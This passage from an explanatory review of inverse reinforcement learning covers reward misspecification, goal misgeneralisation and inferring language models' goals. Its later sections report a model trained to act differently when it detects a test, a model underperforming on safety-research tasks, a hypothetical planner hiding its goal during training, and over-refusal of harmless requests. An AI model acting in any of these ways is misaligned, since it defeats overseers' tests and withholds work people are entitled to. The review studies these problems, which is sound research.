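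Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate the inverse temperature β together with the reward. If the owner's pushes look almost random under every candidate reward, the estimate of β is low, which is a sign that the robot hasn't understood the pushes. The researchers acknowledge that a wrong candidate may explain a push fairly well, and that this becomes more likely as the robot considers more candidates.

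A learner can also mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she eats vegetables only for her health.

Marklund and colleagues show that even a slight confusion of this kind can ruin an agent's behaviour. Their example has three states: waiting, which has a reward of 0; a chore, which has a reward of −1; and a prize. Suppose the prize has a reward of 100 and a waiting agent has a 1 per cent chance at each step of reaching the chore. From there it can go on to the prize, after which it has to wait again. An agent that always goes on to the prize earns an average of about 0.97 per step.

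Now suppose the learner values the chore at +2 because people are pleased to reach it. Staying at the chore seems to earn 2 per step, while moving on seems to earn only (2 + 100) × 0.01 / 1.02, or 1. The agent therefore keeps doing the chore forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, which is the worst possible result. Any value above about 0.99 for the chore has the same effect. Potential shaping would be harmless here because it takes the credit away at the next step.

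IRL methods that model planning are meant to avoid this confusion. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning from people's choices between short clips doesn't avoid it if people judge a clip partly by where it is leading. They describe an agent that played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top rung.

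Habits and reflexes cause a different error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a learner watching a video of a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and instinctively hits back. If the learner treats the punch as a choice, it may infer that the pilot values hitting people. Leaving reflexes out of the data would avoid this, but the video doesn't show the mental process behind the punch, so someone has to decide in advance which movements count as choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems imply that more video wouldn't settle which ones do.

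### Options the demonstrator never had

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, consider a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

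Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by simulating people crossing grids that contained lava. Each person demonstrated the best route available to them, while the robot made a wrong assumption about which routes were available. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on average compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the mistake helped.

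| Routes the robot assumed | Best route open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the mistake usually made no difference. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In these cases, all the person's routes were bad and they chose the least bad one. The robot wrongly believed that they had turned down shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that they wanted long journeys through lava when they wanted the opposite.

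The values in the first two rows are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would give the same demonstration from either set of options, then swapping the set the robot assumes with the set the person actually has turns any loss into an equal gain. The average loss is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming that people had many options, since this makes the last row less likely. That may be sensible on average, but it wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot wrongly assumed the shopper knew about an option.

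### Demonstrators with bad aims

A learner can also do harm when it infers the goal correctly and adopts it. Abbeel and Ng's learner, for example, learned to hit other cars from the "nasty" driver's demonstrations.

An agent that learns by copying can also learn the wrong goal. Google DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that had to visit some spheres in the right order. During training, an expert in the same environment visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert, even though it could observe that it was losing reward.

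Nothing led either learner to evaluate whether its teacher's aims were good. An engineer can at least inspect an inferred goal.

### Why optimisation makes a small error worse

Suppose a robot learns to carry coffee by watching the staff of a crowded café. The staff walk as fast as they can, which is 1 metre per second, and the robot infers that each metre per second of speed is worth 10. Its inferred reward has no feature for spilt coffee. Spills reduce the true reward by the cube of the speed, so the true reward at speed v is 10v − v³. The robot can move at up to 4 metres per second.

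| Speed (metres per second) | Inferred reward | Cost of spills | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 1.8 | 18 | 5.8 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 64 | −24 |

Spills hardly matter at the speeds the staff demonstrate, and the inferred reward ranks those speeds correctly. Going a little faster than the staff is a real improvement. But the robot will choose 4 metres per second, where the inferred reward is furthest from the true reward. An optimiser maximises the inferred reward, which is the true reward plus the error, so it favours states that the learner has overrated.

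Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result for a machine that divides limited resources. If its reward leaves out some of the things a person values and its optimisation converges, the omitted things end up at their lowest possible level. If one of them were any higher, the machine could cut it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something its reward includes.

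Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website scored on advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. The four scores count equally, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each score is 5. If a machine managing the site is rewarded only for revenue and engagement, and no score can fall below zero, it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero. The rewarded part rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss is unlimited when neglected scores can fall without limit. Revising the machine's reward at intervals can prevent this.

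Testing a learned reward on more data like that it was trained on may not reveal that it is wrong. Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a reward with a low average error can still produce a very bad policy. If one kind of action makes up 1 in 10,000 of the examples, the learner could overrate it by the whole range of the reward and still have an average error of 0.01 per cent of that range. The optimiser would then choose that action whenever it could.

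A small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy if the data cover every action in every state. But the error has to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest case, which is impractical in a large world. Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers, but whose training data contained hardly any with a cat emoji in place of every space. Fluri stresses that this is a worst-case analysis and that neural networks often do better.

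An imperfect reward leads to a decline only if its error favours the behaviour that optimisation selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks every output correctly.

Recent experiments with language models have found both declines and plateaus in true performance. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a model to score well on written marking criteria for medical answers. Its true score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and had fallen below that by step 600. The score it was training on kept rising, to 72 per cent.

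Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained models on rewards learned from comparisons between answers, and used two larger reward models as the standard of true quality. By that standard, between 41 and 66 per cent of the apparent improvement was not real, but true quality levelled off instead of collapsing. They attribute the levelling off to a penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour.

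Neither of these rewards came from demonstrations, so the figures don't carry over to IRL. But the mechanism still applies, because an IRL learner also optimises a reward estimated from limited data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same rise and fall in a wide range of simulated environments, and offers a rule for stopping early enough to avoid the fall.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

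A machine can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, using video games, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one game, CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

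Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. An engineer who inspected the CoinRun reward would find nothing wrong with it. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer getting the coin. An IRL observer, which infers the reward from behaviour, faces a similar ambiguity when several rewards fit what it observes. A robot that infers a reward and then trains on it could have both problems.

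In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Like the agent on the ladder, it treated a means as an end, but this time the error was not in the reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a key with no function also influenced a language-model agent, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

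More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another method, in which the agent continued learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there, and then went for the coin.

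In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 1,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most a thousandth of the greatest possible reward. Training that stops within a thousandth of the best possible score could still produce such a mouse.

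One proposed remedy is to have a second program choose the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. For a mouse that always heads for the corner, those are the mazes with the cheese somewhere else. An ideal version of this training provably prevents goal misgeneralisation. Existing versions were more robust than ordinary training but still failed sometimes. The method also needs a correct reward in these unusual mazes, which is where a reward inferred from demonstrations is least reliable.

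### The safety argument for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that machines that learn only to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. They reason that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would let everyone die if they did gain it. A machine that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it is very unlikely to do either. The argument does not rule out lesser harms, since a machine that accurately imitates a reckless driver will also drive recklessly.

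Of the six objections Cohen and Hutter answer, David Krueger's is the most serious for a comparison with IRL, because it implies that an imitator might turn into a learner that infers goals. "Achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might settle on the first. It might then pursue X by means no person would use, such as taking control of everything that could interfere.

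Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all its data. A model in which people act like people in most situations but optimally in a few is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. They add that nobody has ever acted optimally in the sense the objection requires, since even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper doesn't first take over the world to make sure they can finish it.

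This second point is weaker than it looks, because inability may be the only reason people don't take over the world. Much of the same behaviour could fit the description that people do the best they can for X with the means they have, and the predictions from that description would become dangerous only when applied to a machine with greater means. That would be another mistake about which options the demonstrator had.

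The first point answers much of this worry. People get bored, make slips and pass up chances to cheat, so a model that left these things out would often mispredict what people do. The reply is therefore strong for an imitator trained on a broad record of human life, but weaker for one trained on a narrow set of expert demonstrations with the mistakes removed. Cohen and Hutter doubt that anyone could compile a record of purely optimal actions, because people can't recognise them. This is true of complex tasks such as running a company, but people can recognise optimal actions in simpler ones such as arithmetic.

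Cohen and Hutter are less confident in their answer to an objection based on work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The objection is that an imitator might contain a planner with its own goal, which imitates people during training to avoid being changed and pursues that goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter argue that such a planner wouldn't make the imitator more accurate. Its only useful decision would be to let the imitation through every time, so training would tend to replace it with a fixed "yes". They concede that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

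The argument also rests on what individual people have done. A company could run a million fast copies of one person that together did things no individual could, even if each copy was a faithful imitation. The argument also doesn't cover a system that engineers train to imitate people and then improve by reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter regard highly capable agents that plan over the long term as a serious danger. An IRL learner that plans for its inferred reward could become such an agent, because IRL appeals to people partly in the hope that the learner will outperform its teacher.

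### When the machine is more capable than its teacher

A machine that copies its teacher becomes more like the teacher as it gets better at learning, faults included, whereas a machine with the wrong goal gets better at reaching the states where that goal leads to the wrong behaviour. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that language models find more shortcuts to a high reward as they become more capable, while also making real improvements.

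Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent risks only accidents. Accidents can still be serious, as with the clone that braked only when its dashboard light was on, but a clone's failures don't usually become more purposeful as it improves.

In the café, a clone of the staff would carry coffee at 1 metre per second however fast it could move, and earn a true reward of 9. A robot that planned with the correct reward would earn 12.2, and one that planned without a feature for spills would earn −24. Planning earns 3.2 more than the clone if the reward is right and 33 less if the reward leaves out spills. If those are the only possibilities, planning is better on average only when the engineer is more than 91 per cent sure the reward is right.

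The engineer could also let the robot plan but limit it to 1.5 metres per second. Even without a feature for spills, it would then earn 11.6, more than the clone. The penalty in Wang and colleagues' experiments similarly keeps the model close to the behaviour it started with. Fluri and colleagues prove that such penalties can't guarantee a good result in general. To set the right limit, the engineer needs to know roughly the speed at which spills start to matter, and the staff never walked fast enough to show that.

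## Inferring the goals of language models from their behaviour

Developers of large language models first train them to copy human behaviour and infer a goal afterwards. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of human writing. Supervised fine-tuning repeats this on a smaller set of good answers. Both are behavioural cloning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most language model training builds on this kind of imitation.

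Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy examples. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, this is equivalent to a form of IRL, and that the log-probability of each token equals a task reward plus a shaping term. But log-probabilities can serve as a reward that fits any behaviour, so the equivalence doesn't show that a fine-tuned model has a goal beyond producing text like its examples.

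### Learning from comparisons

The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from people's judgements. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns scores that explain their choices. The usual behavioural model is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

With β = 1, an answer that scores 2 higher than another should be preferred 88 per cent of the time. This is the noisy-rationality formula for two options, with the reward R in place of the action value Q. Because the answers are complete, the observer doesn't need transition rules or a discount to get from Q to R. The observer also knows exactly which options the person had, unlike the robot that misread the peanut shopper. The person only has to recognise a good answer, not produce one as a demonstrator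 does.

People's choices can't determine the absolute scores of answers, because the formula uses only differences in score. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The formula also treats people's errors as random. If people tend to mistake length for accuracy, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the language model learns to write long answers.

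Developers then train the language model to maximise the score, with a penalty for straying from its earlier policy, π₀. If β now sets how strongly training follows the score, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(βR(x, y)) / Z(x)

for an answer y to a prompt x, where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model at first gives two answers equally often, one scores 1 higher than the other, and β = 2. After training, it gives the better answer 88 per cent of the time.

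### Treating the model as the demonstrator

An observer can run this calculation backwards:

R(x, y) = (1/β) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + C(x)

C(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so anyone who can compare a model's answers before and after RLHF can estimate the reward, provided that training came close to its optimum. Researchers who chose the training reward themselves can check the estimate against it, which they can rarely do with people. But the formula turns any change in a model into a reward, including one caused by a bug in the training code.

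In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then used large-margin IRL to infer a reward for each model. The inferred rewards correctly classified 84 and 89 per cent of test comments as toxic or harmless. The researchers had already sorted the training examples into toxic and harmless ones, which helped the method considerably, so the result doesn't show that IRL could discover an unknown goal.

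Joselowitz and colleagues kept the reward from each of 60 rounds of fitting on the smaller model. They show eight rewards that classified comments about equally well but scored them differently. Some gave toxic comments large penalties, while others gave harmless comments large bonuses. The researchers consider this variety a strength, because a developer can pick the reward that suits the task, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know which reward shaped the model. Some of the variety doesn't matter, however, because adding a constant to every score can turn a penalty for toxic comments into a bonus for harmless ones without changing how the comments rank.

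Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, measured the difference between rewards in a way that ignores added constants and changes of scale. Their distance runs from 0, for rewards that agree completely, to 2. They collected 20,000 pairs of answers for each model they studied, one answer from before RLHF and one from after it. For the 410-million-parameter model, they compared ordinary maximum-entropy IRL with a version that gave extra weight to the pairs it found hardest:

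| Method | Classification score (F1, out of 1) | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on hard pairs | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The second reward separated toxic text from harmless text better than the first, but it was further from the reward the researchers had used in training. Someone who chose between the two by classification score would have picked the less accurate one.

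*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian IRL to infer a distribution over rewards. The average reward from this distribution scored the detoxified model's answer above the original model's 75 per cent of the time for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77 per cent of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, the paper also compared a single round of inference with five rounds, each starting from the result of the last. Accuracy was almost the same, at 76 and 75 per cent, but the five rounds left a far narrower range of candidate rewards.

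This difference affected the results when the researchers trained the original model on the inferred reward. The first round's reward led it to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words but made no sense. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. However, a narrow range doesn't prove that the inferred reward is correct. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whether data arrive together or in batches, so the narrowing must have come from extra data or from the researchers' approximation.

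The closest match so far comes from *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on each of five known reward models in turn. They inferred each reward by training a network to pick out the trained model's answer from among four answers by the original model. The inferred rewards ranked 84 to 88 per cent of pairs in the same order as the true ones. The researchers then trained fresh copies of the original model on the inferred rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the copies' answers 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

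Plain imitation of the trained model's answers did worse, winning 38.5 per cent of comparisons. But a third method, which learned from both models' answers without a separate reward network, won 49.6 per cent. The advantage over imitation may therefore have come from using the changes RLHF made to the answers, rather than from inferring an explicit reward.

An explicit reward is still useful because people can inspect it. Beigi and colleagues split their reward into features and looked for those that were unusually active in faulty answers. Where training had favoured long answers, they found 22 such features, for faults such as repetition and unnecessary caveats. In an overly cautious model, penalising the suspicious features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of a fault, so it is of little use against faults nobody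 suspects.

All four studies judged success by the reward used in training, which may not be the goal the model learned. An observer who perfectly recovered the reward in CoinRun, for example, would have wrongly expected the agent to go for the coin after the researchers moved it.

### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even an observer who knows an AI system's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the system has a world model (a set of cause-and-effect rules) and chooses whatever that model predicts will work best. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where the observer watched it. This reverses classical IRL, because the observer can see the reward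 but not what the system expects to happen in other environments.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible. In training, 40 per cent of patients had a certain level of blood pressure. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients taking another drug, which brings everyone to that level. Two world models fit the training data exactly:

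| | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients at that level (40%) | 50% | 100% |
| Other training patients (60%) | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone on the new drug, by the first world model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone on the new drug, by the second world model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first world model would choose B, and one with the second would choose A. The models differ on the 60 per cent of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes, because the training data don't show how those patients would respond.

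The data still set limits. With B, the 40 per cent already at that level all do well, so the success rate for everyone is between 40 and 100 per cent. With A it is between 20 and 80 per cent. B's advantage could therefore be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points. The observer can rule out A only if B's worst case is better than A's best case:

P_B(success, z) > P_A(success, z) + 1 − P_A(z)

z is the blood pressure level that the drug produces, and each probability comes from the training data for that treatment. With the same success rates at that level, the condition would hold if more than two thirds of the training patients already had that blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact. Whenever it fails for every alternative to an action, some world model that fits the data makes that action the best choice.

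Watching the system in more environments can narrow the range of possible goals. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, the training data rule out nothing.

Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned a slightly different goal. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own measure of health, which agrees with the real one in at least 90 per cent of successful cases. The range for B's advantage then widens to between −64 and +82 points. If the observer can't assume any link between the two measures, behaviour provides no information about the choice.

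These limits apply to what behaviour can prove, so some world models may still be more plausible than others. A doctor, for example, might have good reason to think that blood pressure affects most patients in similar ways. Bellot and colleagues show that some assumptions about causes tighten the bounds, but those assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the recorded behaviour.

### Tests that a model can recognise

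Safety tests are a way of inferring a model's goals from its behaviour, and they have a further weakness if the model can recognise them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that passing a finite set of tests can't show which goal such a model has. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The tests cover only some of the situations the model could meet.
- The model's behaviour can depend on signs that a test is under way.
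- At least two hypotheses about the model predict the same behaviour in every test and different behaviour elsewhere.

The tests therefore can't separate those two hypotheses. The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which nearly states the conclusion. The proof would work without the second, because tests can't distinguish two policies that agree in every test, whatever the reason they agree. But the second assumption gives a reason to take the third seriously. If a model responds to signs of a test, running thousands more tests with the same signs won't reveal what it does without them.

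Santos-Grueiro also derives a more practical result, a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use. The limit depends on how much information the model receives about which setting it is in. If its only cue identifies the setting correctly 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, the limit implies that no type of response can be more than about 10 percentage points more common in ordinary use than in tests. Making tests resemble ordinary use is therefore worthwhile, but a model that did something disastrous in one ordinary conversation in 1,000 would be well within the limit even if it never did so in tests.

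To show that a model of this kind can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to print "refuse" when its instructions indicated a test and "comply" when they indicated ordinary use. With the instructions used in training, it printed the right label for every new prompt. When the instructions were reworded but kept the same meaning, it printed the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained neither label.

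The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model that switches its behaviour during tests, but not that models develop such a switch without anyone training them to. The failure with new wording is mildly encouraging because it suggests that testers could expose a crude switch by varying their instructions, although a model that recognised tests by their meaning would be harder to detect.

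Tests can also miss failures for simpler reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. The model may simply have had more opportunities to go wrong over a long task.

A poor result can be as ambiguous as a good one, because the model may be either unable or unwilling to do the task. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research, against about 16 per cent when matched tasks were framed as capabilities research. Because the tasks were matched, the difference points towards unwillingness.

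### Evidence from inside the model

Looking inside a model could settle some questions that behaviour leaves open. If researchers could read what the medical AI predicts will happen when a drug changes a patient's blood pressure, they would know which world model it uses. If they could find the part of a language model that responds to signs of a test, they could disable it and see whether the model's answers change.

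It is hard to be sure what an internal feature represents. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that a feature reflects a stable goal rather than a superficial rule or a habit that appears only in tests. The features that Beigi and colleagues found are also limited because they belong to the reward network the researchers trained, not to the language model itself. The features' names are only hypotheses, which GPT-4o produced by summarising the 100 passages that activated each feature most strongly.

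Internal evidence also comes from a limited set of inputs, so a feature that tracks one thing in the laboratory may track something else in use. For now, internal evidence can help researchers choose between explanations they have already thought of, but it can't prove that a model has a particular goal. Researchers could measure its reliability by training models with hidden switches like Santos-Grueiro's and asking a second team to find the switches without knowing the cue. The second team should also examine models without a switch, to measure how often it reports one that isn't there.
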